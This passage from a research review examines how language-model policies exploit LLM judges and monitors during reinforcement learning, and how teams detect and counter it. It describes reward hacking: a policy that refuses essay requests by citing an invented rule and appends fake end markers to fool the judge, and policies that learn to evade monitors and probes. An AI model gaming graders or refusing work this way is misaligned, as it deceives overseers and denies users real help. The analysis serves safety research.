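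That same checker also accepted some wrong answers because it allowed a relative error of one part in ten thousand. It rejected every answer that was off by one when the right answer was below 10,000, and accepted every such answer when the right answer was 10,000 or more. A judge that correctly rejected these answers, such as 10,001 when the right answer was 10,000, would then appear to have made false-negative errors, but only on questions with large answers.

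Xin trained no policies, and real responses don't contain these variations at equal rates, so the acceptance figures don't estimate how often a checker fails in practice. But they show that a change in a policy's punctuation can have a large effect on the measurements.

### How a final period can look like exploitation

Suppose a policy gives 1,000 answers, 600 of them right. The judge accepts 540 of the right ones and 120 of the 400 wrong ones, and at first the checker makes no mistakes. Later in training, the policy starts ending some answers with a period, and the checker rejects those answers, including 120 of the 600 right ones. The period doesn't affect the judge, which still accepts 90% of those 120, or 108. Neither the policy's true accuracy nor the judge has changed.

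| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Checker marks right | 600 | 480 |
| Checker marks wrong | 400 | 520 |
| Judge accepts, of those marked wrong | 120 | 228 |
| Apparent false-positive rate | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Judge's acceptance rate | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Verified accuracy | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Acceptance gap | +0.06 | +0.18 |
| Phantom rate | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Every measure of disagreement has got worse, and accuracy seems to have dropped by 12 points. In general, if the checker misses a share m of the right answers, and the judge treats those like any other right answer,

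apparent FPR = ((1 − a) × FPR + a × m × (1 − FNR)) / ((1 − a) + a × m)

where a is the true accuracy. If the habit spread to 36% of the right answers, the apparent rate would reach 0.51. Wang's fooled fraction would then be 0.3, and the alarm for exploitation would go off.

One clue is that the acceptance rate did not change, whereas it rose sharply in Wang's and Zhou's exploited runs. But acceptance could also stay the same if the policy got worse while the judge became easier to fool, so someone still has to read the disputed answers. Here, 108 of the 228 are right, so a random sample of 50 would contain about 24 correct ones. In Wang's hand check of such a sample, only 5.7% were right. In Zhang's study, about half of the disputed programs had no bug, so treating the extra tests as the truth would have roughly doubled the number of false positives.

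### Who notices a formatting defect

Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026), in *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, trained policies on geometry problems with a checker that failed to remove a typeset degree sign, so it marked 62° wrong when the key said 62. When they fixed this error and rescored 57,600 responses, 237 verdicts changed, all from incorrect to correct.

That is 0.4% of the responses and would barely change an overall rate. The policies were right about 36% of the time, so if a judge accepted 30% of their wrong answers and 90% of their right ones, the defect would raise the judge's apparent false-positive rate from 0.300 to 0.304. The effect could be much larger if only questions about angles were counted. Cakiroglu and colleagues also warn that policies can change their formatting during training, so the same defect can affect a trained policy and its untrained version differently.

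Their checker had also supplied the training reward for some of the policies. That may limit the problem, since training would push a policy to drop a degree sign that lost it reward. Egashira and colleagues saw policies abandon a formatting mark their checker rejected, and Gupta and Joshi cite a policy that switched to Chinese to get past a checker that rejected English. On an audit set, the checker's verdicts don't affect the reward, so nothing discourages a format it can't read, and a judge that scores the format highly would encourage it. Checker mistakes may therefore increase faster on tasks used only for monitoring than on those that also supply verified rewards.

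### Wrong answers in the key

A checker can't help when the known answer is wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit that found annotation errors in 62% of a sample of database-query problems, and another that found mistakes in 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a widely used coding benchmark. If the answer key is wrong, a judge that accepts the right answer appears to make a false positive. As the policy improves and gives that answer more often, the number of apparent errors grows, even though the judge and the policy are both doing well.

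Whether a team notices a mistake in the answer key depends partly on whether the judge sees the reference answer. A judge that doesn't see it may repeatedly disagree with the key on the same few questions, which makes those questions easy to find. A judge that sees the wrong reference will probably accept responses that match it and reject correct ones. Its verdicts then agree with the key, and if those verdicts are used in the reward, the policy learns the wrong answer.

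## Whether the signal carries over to tasks without an answer key

A team that has fixed its checker and its answer key can trust the log on tasks with known answers. On tasks where the judge's score is the whole reward, the log helps only if a policy that exploits the judge on those tasks also exploits it on questions with known answers.

### How the log could stay flat

Suppose a run mixes math problems, which an answer checker rewards, with requests for advice, which a judge rewards. The judge also scores the math answers, but only for monitoring. The policy learns to give confident advice that skips the hard part of a question, because the judge scores such advice highly. Skipping the hard part of a math problem leads to a wrong answer and no reward, so training discourages it there. The policy can easily distinguish the two kinds of task, so it can learn to skip the hard part only when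 giving advice. The judge's false-positive rate on math might then stay at 0.30 while its average score for advice rises from 0.5 to 0.9, even though the advice gets no better.

A known-answer log is better at detecting exploits that add superficial features to an answer than exploits that replace the work behind it. Headings, polite closings and self-praise don't lower the verified score on math problems, because the checker reads only the final answer. The policy can therefore bring these habits over from the advice tasks, and *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* found that habits of this kind do spread to new questions.

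Li and colleagues, who trained a tiny network on multiplication problems, also derived a condition for when a wrong answer spreads across questions. Training reinforces the answer when the share of its probability that falls on questions where it earns a reward exceeds the model's overall pass rate, with each question weighted by how strongly training on it affects the others. They did not study mixed rewards, but the condition suggests what might happen. Suppose a judge scores 20% of the tasks, the policy uses some evasion equally often on every task, and only the judge accepts it. If the pass rate is 50% and training on each task affects all the others equally, the share is 20%, so training suppresses the evasion everywhere. But if training on one kind of task has no effect on the other, only the judge's tasks count toward what the policy does on them. The share is then 100%, so the evasion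 spreads on those tasks and disappears from the rest.

### Mixed runs have not settled the question

No published study appears to have measured a judge's errors on both known-answer and judge-only tasks in the same training run. The closest is *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), which trained Llama-3.1-8B on both kinds of task and reported test scores. An answer checker rewarded correct answers to math problems, and a reward model rewarded replies to ordinary user requests. The table shows accuracy on 500 math problems and scores on ArenaHard, a benchmark of user requests where GPT-4o judged the responses.

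| Training tasks | Math accuracy | ArenaHard score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4 | 27.8 |
| Math only | 58.7 | 34.9 |
| User requests only | 35.0 | 50.4 |
| Both | 57.3 | 57.1 |

Training on user requests alone lowered math accuracy by 12 points, and adding verified math problems to the same run prevented this. Verified rewards therefore protect performance on the tasks they cover, which is a premise of the argument for doubt. The ArenaHard score gives no sign that this made the policy's replies to users worse. But GPT-4o may share some of the reward model's preferences, and the team thinks verified rewards help on ArenaHard because it includes math and code.

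The reward model was known to favor long responses, and the policy's responses kept getting longer in the runs on user requests. To handle this, the team used a length-corrected reward to choose checkpoints. It did not report how the reward model's errors changed in the mixed run, so the results can't show whether a log on the math problems would have revealed this bias. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric methods, cites a similar comparison in which verified rewards plus rubric rewards beat either alone, but that result also concerns quality rather than what a log could detect.

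A team could test whether the signal carries over by treating some known-answer tasks as if they had no key. The judge would score these tasks without seeing the reference answer, its score would be the whole reward, and the key would be used only to log whether answers were correct. If the judge's false-positive rate rose on these tasks but stayed flat on tasks rewarded by the key, a team relying on the usual audit set would miss the reward hacking on tasks without a key. The team would have to assign whole categories to each reward, for example history questions to the judge and math to the key. If it split one category at random, the policy could not tell the two groups apart, and the verified rewards would discourage exploitation in both.

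### Stronger judges in place of the key

Other researchers have measured exploitation on the open-ended tasks themselves, with stronger judges standing in for the key. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a policy with seven billion parameters on medical and science questions with rubrics. They used either a weak judge (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B), and a reference panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Every 25 iterations, the policy answered the same 300 test questions in each domain. A criterion is newly credited if the training judge marks it as met now but did not 25 iterations earlier. Then

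exploitation rate = weight of newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects / weight of all newly credited criteria

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same 25-point rise under the weak medical judge. A separate test on HealthBench, with GPT-4.1 as grader, supports the finding that quality suffered. The policy trained with the weak judge improved from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200 and then slipped to 0.277, losing about a fifth of its gain, although the paper's text gives a quarter. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and stayed close to that score.

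The exploitation rate can also rise because the policy is learning more slowly, even if it isn't exploiting the judge more. Suppose there are 1,000 criteria of equal weight. The judge credits every criterion that a response meets and a random 10% of those it doesn't, chosen independently at each checkpoint. Early in training, the policy goes from meeting 300 criteria to meeting 400. The judge had already credited 10 of those 100 by mistake, so 90 of its new credits are right. Of the 600 criteria that the policy still fails, the judge had not credited 540, and it now wrongly credits 54 of those. The exploitation rate is 54 / 144, or 38%. Later, the policy goes from meeting 400 criteria to meeting 430. Now 27 new credits are right and 51 are wrong, so the rate is 51 / 78, or 65%.

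This is almost exactly the rise in the weak medical run, yet in the example the judge is as reliable as before and the policy is only learning more slowly, without exploiting anything. The reward curves are better evidence of exploitation. If a judge's error rates stay constant, its reward can't rise more than the panel's, but the weak judge's reward rose sharply while the panel's rose much less and then levelled off. Some of the increase in the exploitation rate may still come from slower learning.

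Mahmoud and colleagues had language models sort 53,447 cases where a judge wrongly gave credit for a rubric criterion. In 36% of them, the response met only some parts of a multi-part criterion. In 35%, the judge credited something the response had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different claim. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the strong one, in nearly the same proportions. A judge that only decides whether a final answer matches has few chances to make such mistakes, so its accuracy on math may be a poor guide to how it applies a rubric. A closer test would delete one part from responses that meet a two-part criterion and check whether the judge still gives credit.

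The panel also makes mistakes. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the graders with human experts on about 3,200 pass-or-fail marks in each domain. They scored each grader out of 100 using macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies passes and fails. In medicine, the panel members scored 79.7 to 80.9, the strong training judge 80.2, and the weak one 76.3. By this measure, the panel was no better than the strong training judge, so some of the 15–21% of credits it rejected may have been correct. The responses came from GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, not from policies trained on a judge's scores, so the panel's accuracy late in training is unknown.

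### A stopping signal from the policy's own probabilities

Running three of the strongest available models at every checkpoint is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also proposed a check that needs no judge during training. They call it the self-internalization gap. At each checkpoint, the policy answers questions with the rubric in its prompt. The team then computes how probable the policy finds each of these answers, per token, with the rubric and without it:

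gap = average log-probability without the rubric − average log-probability with it

The gap is normally negative, because answers written to a rubric are more probable when the rubric is in the prompt. If the average early in training is −0.9 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.4. If the averages are later −0.7 and −0.5, the gap has narrowed to −0.2, and the policy now writes more like it would with the rubric in its prompt.

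Before any training, the panel scored the policy's medical answers 0.25 when the policy answered without the rubric and 0.75 when it had the rubric. The answers with the rubric scored between 0.75 and 0.83 throughout the weak-judge run, so they are a fairly stable target. The policy's answers without the rubric should move toward that target while it is learning to meet the criteria, and stop doing so when it is learning to exploit the judge.

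In all four main runs, the gap followed the panel's reward closely, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judges, it peaked in the middle of training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, and then levelled off or reversed. The weak judges' own rewards peaked at or near the end, so they gave no reason to stop earlier. For the three sizes of policy trained with the weak medical judge, stopping at the gap's peak would have lost at most 0.13% in panel reward, against 0.45–1.81% for stopping where the judge's reward was highest. Even the larger loss was small by this measure. Each configuration had only one training run, so it is unclear how well the stopping point would hold up with other random seeds.

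### What the rubric leaves out

The self-internalization gap measures progress toward answers that follow the rubric, so it can't reveal a flaw in the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training. When the panel's models used the rubric to compare responses to 500 questions, they preferred the trained policy to the untrained one on 85.8% of the questions. Without the rubric, they preferred the untrained policy on 78.4%.

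On a scale from 1 to 7, the judges without a rubric rated responses higher on completeness after training (4.6 to 5.6) but lower on factual correctness (4.9 to 4.0) and conciseness (5.7 to 2.8). Responses had nearly tripled in length. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the weight in these rubrics rewarded a response for including something, such as at least three symptoms of a disease. Only 8.6% penalized errors or unwanted content, because it is much harder to list every way an answer could mislead. HealthBench rubrics are more balanced, at 76.1% and 22.5%, and the conflict there was weaker: the judges with and without the rubric disagreed in this direction on 33% of questions with a clear winner, compared with 70% in the main test.

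The 78.4% may overstate how often a neutral reader would prefer the untrained policy. The prompt for the rubric-free judges asked them to rate conciseness and pay special attention to false claims. It also told them to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, accurate response, and the first description fits the trained policy's style fairly well. No physicians compared the responses.

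Neither a better judge nor a panel of judges can fix a gap in the rubric they apply. *RubricArmor* (2026) argues that methods which act during training leave such defects in place, and proposes repairing the rubrics before training starts. To notice the problem during a run, a team needs a comparison that doesn't use the rubric.

### Removing criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* tracked the same kind of disagreement on questions from outside the training data. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini. The "gold" judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs 20 times as much, and it graded responses only every 20 steps. On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then began to fall, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. The gap between them widened from 29 to 44 points. On science questions, the gold score fell about 22 points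 from its peak.

The paper attributes this to exploitation, arguing that a fixed bias in either judge can neither create nor remove the divergence. As calculated earlier, if a judge's error rates are constant, the gap can widen without exploitation, but the training judge's score can't rise while the gold score falls, as it did in these runs. The opposite directions of the curves are therefore good evidence that error rates changed. The size of the gap is not, and the paper does not interpret it.

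The paper acknowledges that the gold judge's errors could also have changed with the policy. It points out that late responses were largely repeated headers and placeholder lists, which suggests that the gold judge was right to mark them down. On the science questions, every late response also hit the length limit, so some of the fall may come from answers that were cut off.

The proposed remedy removes a random share of each rubric's criteria from the reward at every step. All responses to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so GRPO can still compare them. A policy that opens every answer with a bulleted summary then earns credit for "well-organized" only on the steps that keep that criterion.

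Dropout doesn't change which responses lead on average, but it makes some advantages noisier than others. Suppose one response beats its group average by 5 points on a single criterion, and another beats it by 1 point on each of five criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of removal, both lead by 2.5 points on average before GRPO rescales the rewards, but the standard deviation is 2.5 for the first response and about 1.1 for the second. The paper argues, as intuition and not as an established mechanism, that this noise slows learning of tricks that depend on one criterion. By the same reasoning, it would slow learning less for a trick that satisfies several criteria at once. If two criteria reward nearly the same thing, independent removal at 50% eliminates both only a quarter of the time. The paper therefore tested removing similar criteria together, which worked better than independent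 removal at every model size.

The table shows results for the eight-billion-parameter policy, averaged over steps 400–600. A criterion is overclaimed if the training judge credits it and the gold judge rejects it.

| Criteria removed | Medical gold score | Medical overclaimed | Science gold score | Science overclaimed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.4% | 50.4% | 37.3% |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.9% | 56.8% | 29.8% |
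| About 50% | 30.1% | 37.2% | 57.4% | 29.5% |

The training reward was between 97.6% and 98.0% in all three medical runs, so it did not reveal these differences. The best gold scores during training were also close (30.9–31.5% on medical questions). Dropout mainly reduced the later decline, so it is most useful to a team that can't tell when to stop training. But the gold score on science questions still fell 18.0 points with 30% removal and 16.4 with 50%. The smallest policy gained nothing on medical questions with 50% removal. Each condition had one run, so the gains of one or two points on medical questions could be noise.

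### When the reference judge is fooled too

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found a case in which the reference judge's scores rose along with exploitation. The reference judge was GPT-OSS-120B, which Mahmoud and colleagues had used as their strong training judge. It scored about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and the team trained smaller judges to predict those scores, some directly and others after reasoning in writing. They then trained three policies with four to eight billion parameters on the smaller judges' scores for up to 1,200 steps.

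Judges that didn't reason produced the familiar pattern, in which the training judge's scores approached 9 while the gold judge's eventually fell. Larger judges delayed this but did not prevent it. With judges that reasoned, the gold judge's scores kept rising, slowly at first and then much faster after 700 to 1,000 steps, so a team watching the two scores would have seen both improve.

Liu and colleagues then read about 100 responses from the Llama policy, and all of them used the same trick. When asked for an essay on habits that lead to success, for example, the policy refused and cited an invented platform rule against writing essays. It then added a line that appeared to mark the end of its response, a note that the refusal was correct, and the text of the invented rule. The gold judge accepted this, even after the team rewrote the judging prompt specifically to counter the trick.

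The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, which was not used in training. On the creative writing part of a newer version of ArenaHard, GPT-4.1 preferred the policy's responses to a baseline model's about 90% of the time, which ranked the policy above Gemini 2.5. The trick was less effective on the benchmark's hard prompts, where the policy scored 39.1%. The two other policies did worse on the benchmark, which the team attributes to differences between the starting models.

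The gold judge was probably so easy to fool because the reasoning judges had learned from its written reasoning as well as its scores. When the team trained reasoning judges on the scores alone, the policies again fooled only the training judge, and the gold judge's scores revealed it. A reference judge that has taught the training judge is likely to share its weaknesses. Agreement with the gold judge on ordinary responses did not predict whether policies would fool it too. A judge with 14 billion parameters that didn't reason but had rubrics from the gold judge agreed with the gold judge slightly better (0.897, where 1 is perfect) than the best reasoning judge did (0.893), yet its policies fooled only the training judge.

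An answer key would have immediately exposed this trick on any question where the policy used it, because a refusal contains no answer to match. But if the key also supplied the reward on those questions, the policy would have an incentive to refuse only on questions without a key. Simple counts on the open-ended tasks, such as how often the policy refuses, would have caught the trick without a judge.

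### Choosing a reference

Using several reference judges helps less than their number suggests because they share many mistakes, as the juries described earlier do. Hossain and colleagues found even more overlap among the most accurate judges they tested, including those from different providers, and Kohli concluded that weighting the votes differently can't make up for it. The same problem affects rubric judges. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports that three language-model judges repeated a set of 92 errors that another judge made on HealthBench 55.8% of the time, against a baseline of 27.5%. A panel of those three never beat the most accurate single judge, and on one dataset it was 12.8 points worse.

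For monitoring, one accurate judge with no connection to the training judge may therefore be as useful as a panel, and cheaper. Without an answer key, it can still reveal when the training judge's scores rise without matching gains in its own, and which criteria are responsible. But it is also a language model, so a policy that learns to exploit the training judge may exploit it too. People need to read some responses from late in training that both judges score highly, since comparing the judges would never flag them.

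## Using the disagreement to change the reward

When the disagreement rises and no ordinary explanation accounts for it, a team can change the reward, the judge or the mix of tasks. The change that helps depends on whether the exploited tasks have an answer key.

### How much weight correctness needs

On known-answer tasks, the obvious change is to raise w, the weight on the answer checker's verdict. As shown earlier, a wrong response earns more than a right one when its rubric score is higher by more than w / (1 − w). If d is the difference between the two rubric scores, this condition rearranges to

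w < d / (1 + d)

If d is 0.6, the break-even weight is 0.6 / 1.6, so w has to be above 0.375. A team can measure d on the audit set by comparing the rubric scores of right and wrong responses to the same question. The team has to repeat the measurement during training because exploitation makes d grow.

The break-even weight is only a minimum, since GRPO reinforces every response that beats its group's average. Suppose a correct response has a rubric score of 0.4 and three wrong ones score 0.9, 0.3 and 0.3. The break-even weight between the correct response and the highest-scoring wrong one is 0.33. At w = 0.5, the rewards are 0.70, 0.45, 0.15 and 0.15, and the advantages are +1.47, +0.38, −0.92 and −0.92. The correct response gets the highest reward, but the update still reinforces the wrong response that scored 0.9. Its advantage becomes negative only when w is above 0.63.

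Hard questions raise the required weight further, because a policy that tries to solve a problem often fails. Suppose a serious attempt is right with probability p, and a shortcut is never right but has a rubric score that is higher by d. The shortcut then has the higher average reward when

w < d / (d + p)

With d = 0.6, this threshold is 0.375 if serious attempts always succeed, 0.67 if they succeed 30% of the time, and 0.86 if they succeed 10% of the time. GRPO's rescaling changes the exact figures, but a weight that is safe on easy questions can be far too low on hard ones.

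*Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) proves a related result for a simplified policy trained with GRPO's average updates. One action always earns an extra reward, while another earns the reward for a correct answer only some of the time. If the two rewards count equally, the policy ends up always taking the first action, even if it initially takes the other more often.

Their experiments show the same thing in language models. They trained a 1.7-billion-parameter policy on correctness plus a bonus for responses under 200 tokens. When asked for the remainder when 46^925 is divided by 21, it answered only "1". A policy trained on correctness alone found the right answer, 4, in 205 tokens. Lowering the bonus's weight delayed the collapse but did not prevent it, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

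They propose a gate instead of a lower weight, so that a response earns the extra reward only if its answer is right. For a four-billion-parameter policy with the brevity bonus, at least one of four attempts was right on 58.1% of problems with the gate and on 22.0% without it. The gated policy's responses were also 44% shorter than those of a policy trained on correctness alone. The extra rewards in these experiments were for qualities such as brevity and fast programs, so the figures may not apply to rubrics. A gated rubric reward could be

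R = correct × (1 + λ × rubric score)

where λ sets the size of the extra credit. In a group with no right answer, every reward is 0, so the judge can't steer the update at all. However, the policy also learns nothing from such groups, which are common on hard questions.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, tested nearly the opposite arrangement, in which right answers earned 1 and wrong ones earned up to 0.5, depending on how far the judge estimated the solution had got before its first error. The partial credit ranks responses even in groups with no right answer, which made up 42–51% of the groups in their run, and the cap keeps every wrong response below every right one. After 50 training steps on hard problems, the policy solved 75.7% of a standard set of 500 math problems, compared with 75.3% for a policy trained on the answer key alone and 72.2% before training.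 The interval for the 0.4-point difference runs from −1.3 to 2.1, so the partial credit had no clear benefit and did no visible harm.

### A blend in practice

*V-Rubrics*, which trains models to answer questions about images, uses the blended reward with three differences that affect the break-even calculation.

A language model, rather than a rule-based checker, computes the answer term by comparing the final answer with the reference. So giving that term more weight protects correctness only as long as the comparison is reliable.

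The rubrics also list pitfalls, which are common errors. A confirmed pitfall cancels both the answer credit and the rubric credit. If the judge confirms one by mistake, a correct answer can lose all its credit, whatever the weights.

The best-performing version of the method also standardizes the answer verdicts and each rubric criterion separately within the group before adding them. This gives rare features more influence. Suppose four of eight responses are right, and one of the wrong responses is the only one that meets the criteria. Standardized, a right answer counts +1 and a wrong one −1, while meeting the criteria counts +2.65 and failing them −0.38. That wrong response then has a higher advantage than the right ones whenever the answer term's weight is below 0.60. With the ordinary blend, which adds the terms before normalizing, the threshold is 0.5.

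*V-Rubrics* reports that the blend beat training on answers alone, with the largest gains on questions that require knowledge or careful reading of an image. The comparison measures benchmark accuracy, so it doesn't show whether the rubric judge's errors grew during training.

### Tasks that only the judge can score

Raising w doesn't change the reward on judge-only tasks, because that reward has no checker term. For these tasks, a team can give them a smaller share of the run, stop training on them earlier, or improve the judge.

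A smaller share probably delays exploitation more than it prevents it, as may have happened in Su's mixed runs. That may be enough if the run ends before exploitation starts. Stopping early could help for a similar reason, and the self-internalization gap described earlier gives one way to choose when to stop.

There is better evidence for improving the judge. Agnihotri and Kapoor used a 26-billion-parameter judge, built by the company they work for, that outputs the probability that an answer is correct. Without reference answers, it provided the only reward for a 1.7-billion-parameter policy. After 100 steps, the policy's accuracy rose from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on the answer key and 72.8% for random rewards.

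The researchers also logged whether each of the 25,600 training responses matched the answer key, without letting this affect the reward. The average reward stayed four to six points below the policy's true accuracy throughout. In Wang's experiments, by contrast, the policy exploited a three-billion-parameter judge after about 1,100 responses. An average can hide errors that cancel, and there was only one run with this reward. But in a second run on hard problems, the share of wrong answers that the judge accepted stayed at 9–10%.

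The same study shows that a judge can become unreliable when the tasks change. Agnihotri and Kapoor adjusted the judge's probabilities using 1,024 labeled answers to math problems of mixed difficulty. On the hard problems, the judge's average probability was 0.28, but only 17% of the answers were right. The adjustment also transferred poorly to code, where only 74% of the answers that the judge's raw output scored above 0.9 were right. They suggest, but did not test, readjusting the judge on about a hundred labeled hard answers. A team that adjusts a judge on math problems with known answers and then uses it to score medical advice is relying on the adjustment to carry over to a much less similar task.

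Another way to use known answers is to train the judge on them. *VERA* (2026) uses verified labels to estimate where a judge is reliable, then periodically retrains the judge on newly verified examples and some from earlier rounds. If the new examples come from the current policy, this could let the judge keep up as the policy's responses change.

Before using a judge, a team can check whether its scores distinguish between responses. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continued training of large models, compares the variation in a judge's scores across different responses to the same prompt with the variation when it rescores the same response. If the two are similar, the reward is mostly noise. This test can't detect errors that the judge makes consistently. GPT-4o gave Su's responses almost the same grades each of the five times it scored them, so it would probably have passed the test.

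If a team knows which feature a policy exploits, it can penalize that feature directly. In *Judging the Judges* (Liu, Harrington and colleagues, 2026), 42.9% of responses from a policy trained on GPT-4o-mini's scores hit a 4,000-character limit. With a length penalty, 0.2% did, and the policy's score on a medical benchmark rose slightly, from 0.296 to 0.314. A length penalty doesn't prevent exploits that don't depend on length, such as the short wrong answers in Wang's and Zhou's runs.

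### Correcting the reward for known error rates

A team that has measured a judge's error rates might try to remove the errors from the reward mathematically. The method applies the earlier formula for estimated accuracy to each response's reward r, which is 1 for acceptance and 0 for rejection. Subtracting the FPR brings the average for wrong answers to 0, and dividing by Youden's J brings the average for right answers to 1:

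corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

If the judge's false positive rate is 0.30 and its false negative rate is 0.10, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.70 / 0.60, or about 1.17, and a rejected one gets −0.30 / 0.60, or −0.50. The judge accepts right answers 90% of the time, so their average reward is 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 ≈ 1. It accepts wrong answers 30% of the time, so their average reward is 0.3 × 1.17 − 0.7 × 0.5 ≈ 0.

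Standard GRPO cancels this correction. If the judge accepts two of four responses, the correction changes the rewards from 1, 1, 0 and 0 to 1.17, 1.17, −0.50 and −0.50. After GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1 with or without the correction. Cai and colleagues, who developed the correction for this kind of training, point out the problem and skip the division by the group's standard deviation.

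Even then, the default method cancels most of the correction. It subtracts the average corrected reward of the other responses in the group, which removes the FPR from the numerator and leaves the ordinary difference between rewards, multiplied by 1 / 0.60. This works like a higher learning rate, so any gain over standard GRPO must come from the change of scale, not from identifying which verdicts were wrong. A run with uncorrected rewards and the same fixed scale would test this directly.

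Cai and colleagues also tested a second method, which does change the update and needs only the FNR. It multiplies the update for each accepted response by FNR (+0.10 in the example) and for each rejected response by FNR − 1 (−0.90). On average, right answers then get no push and wrong answers are pushed down by 0.60, the judge's Youden's J, so the policy improves by avoiding wrong answers. Unlike standard GRPO, this method still updates the policy when the judge rejects every response in a group, though it then pushes the policy away from all of them.

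They applied this method to a rule-based math checker and estimated its FNR by having a small language model reread a sample of the rejected answers. For four policies, accuracy averaged over six math benchmarks was 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than with the uncorrected checker. When they used the language model's verdicts directly as the reward, the policies did worse than with the uncorrected checker. The evidence for the method is therefore strongest for correcting a checker's false negatives.

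The correction fails when the policy exploits the judge, because it assumes that the judge is equally likely to accept every wrong answer. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of wrong answers that end with a reassuring phrase and 10% of those that don't, and a quarter of the policy's wrong answers end that way. The overall FPR is 0.30, as before. After the correction, wrong answers without the phrase earn −0.33 on average, but those with it earn 0.9 × 1.17 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 1, the same as right answers. Training therefore rewards adding the phrase to wrong answers. If the policy adds it to all of them, the FPR reaches 0.90. With an FNR of 0.10, the denominator is then 0 and the correction is undefined.

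When errors depend on style, Cai and colleagues recommend also improving the checker. They tested errors that depended on the answer's format, and their second method reached an average accuracy of 31.9%, compared with 17.6% without a correction. But only the FNR varied with format in that test, and the FPR stayed at 0.20. A policy could therefore lose reward for a correct answer in a bad format, but it could not gain reward for a wrong answer by changing its style.

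### Using disagreement between judges

A team without an answer key can use two judges to check each other. Liu, Harrington and colleagues tried this with RaRE (Rubrics as Rewards with Ensembles).

The first method gives more weight to more confident judges. Each judge rates a response from 1 to 5, and the probabilities it assigns to the five ratings give an average and a variance. Its confidence is 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one judge puts 90% on a rating of 4 and 10% on a 5, while the other is split evenly between 1 and 3. Their averages are 4.1 and 2.0, and their confidences are 0.92 and 0.50. Weighting the averages by confidence gives a combined rating of 3.36, compared with 3.05 for a plain average.

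The second method removes the influence of responses on which the judges strongly disagree. If their ratings differ by more than a set share of the scale, for example 30%, the response gets the average reward of the rest of its group, so its advantage is 0. The two ratings above differ by 2.1 out of a possible 4 points, so that response would not affect training.

They trained a four-billion-parameter policy on medical and science rubrics. The best policy trained on a single judge scored 0.339 on HealthBench. Averaging two judges' ratings gave 0.307, and also dropping the roughly 5% of responses on which the judges disagreed most gave 0.347. The same combination with a different pair of judges gave 0.364.

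The last figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o-mini graded the HealthBench responses and was also one of the two judges that supplied the reward. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini would also have scored well on the test. The science results don't have this problem, because the benchmark has known answers. RaRE got 41.2% of them right, averaged over five training runs, and the best single judge got 40.6%. This difference is too small to settle the question.

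Dropping disputed responses should help against exploits that work on only one judge. Unlike in Zhou's three-judge experiment, satisfying one more judge can lower the reward under RaRE, because a response is removed from the update when one judge scores it high and the other scores it low. But RaRE does nothing about wrong answers that both judges rate highly, and training can make such answers more common, as it did in Zhou's experiment. Liu and colleagues chose judges from different companies to reduce shared errors, but the earlier studies of juries showed that judges from different providers still share many of them.

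### Acting on a monitor's verdict

A monitor is a separate scorer that looks for signs of reward hacking. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied what happens when a monitor's verdicts affect the reward. The main task was programming, with a loophole that let the policy earn full reward without solving the problem. For each set-up, the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter policy ten times with GRPO, and they lowered the reward of any response that the monitor flagged. Some monitors were language-model judges, and others were probes, which are small classifiers that read the policy's internal activations.

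With either kind of monitor, most runs still ended in reward hacking. The policy learned to exploit the loophole in ways the monitor did not flag. To test whether the monitors were simply too inaccurate, the researchers simulated monitors by flipping a random share of the true labels. Simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy did as well as or better than real monitors that had been at least as accurate before training. The simulated monitors' errors were random, so the policy could not learn to exploit them.

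They also estimated average rewards to explain why a simulated monitor worked. With a monitor that was right 90% of the time, cheating earned 0.8 on average and an honest attempt about 1.25, assuming that honest attempts succeeded 35% of the time. Honest attempts would earn less on harder problems, so the same monitor might not be enough. The calculation of w above depends on success rates in the same way.

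Four language-model judges did about equally well on a fixed test before training, but the stronger ones lost less accuracy during training. The policy solved 19.4% of test problems after training with the strongest judge, GLM 5.1, compared with 12.7% after training with Qwen3 235B. Writing out reasoning first made one judge better and another worse. The policy also evaded judges it had never trained against. In three runs where the accuracy of the judge used in training fell by 43%, the accuracy of three other judges fell by 30–34%. A team that replaces an exploited judge should therefore test the new one on responses from late in training.

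Wong and colleagues then varied how strongly the monitor affected the reward. Weak penalties did not prevent reward hacking. Strong penalties prevented it more often, but the policy also learned to evade the monitor, because avoiding the penalty became the easiest way to earn reward. With the strongest graded penalty, 40% of the probe runs ended with the policy giving only incorrect responses. Dropping flagged responses from the update instead of penalizing them stopped the policy from shifting its activations to avoid the probe, though some runs still exploited the loophole. For judges, dropping responses was no better than penalizing them.

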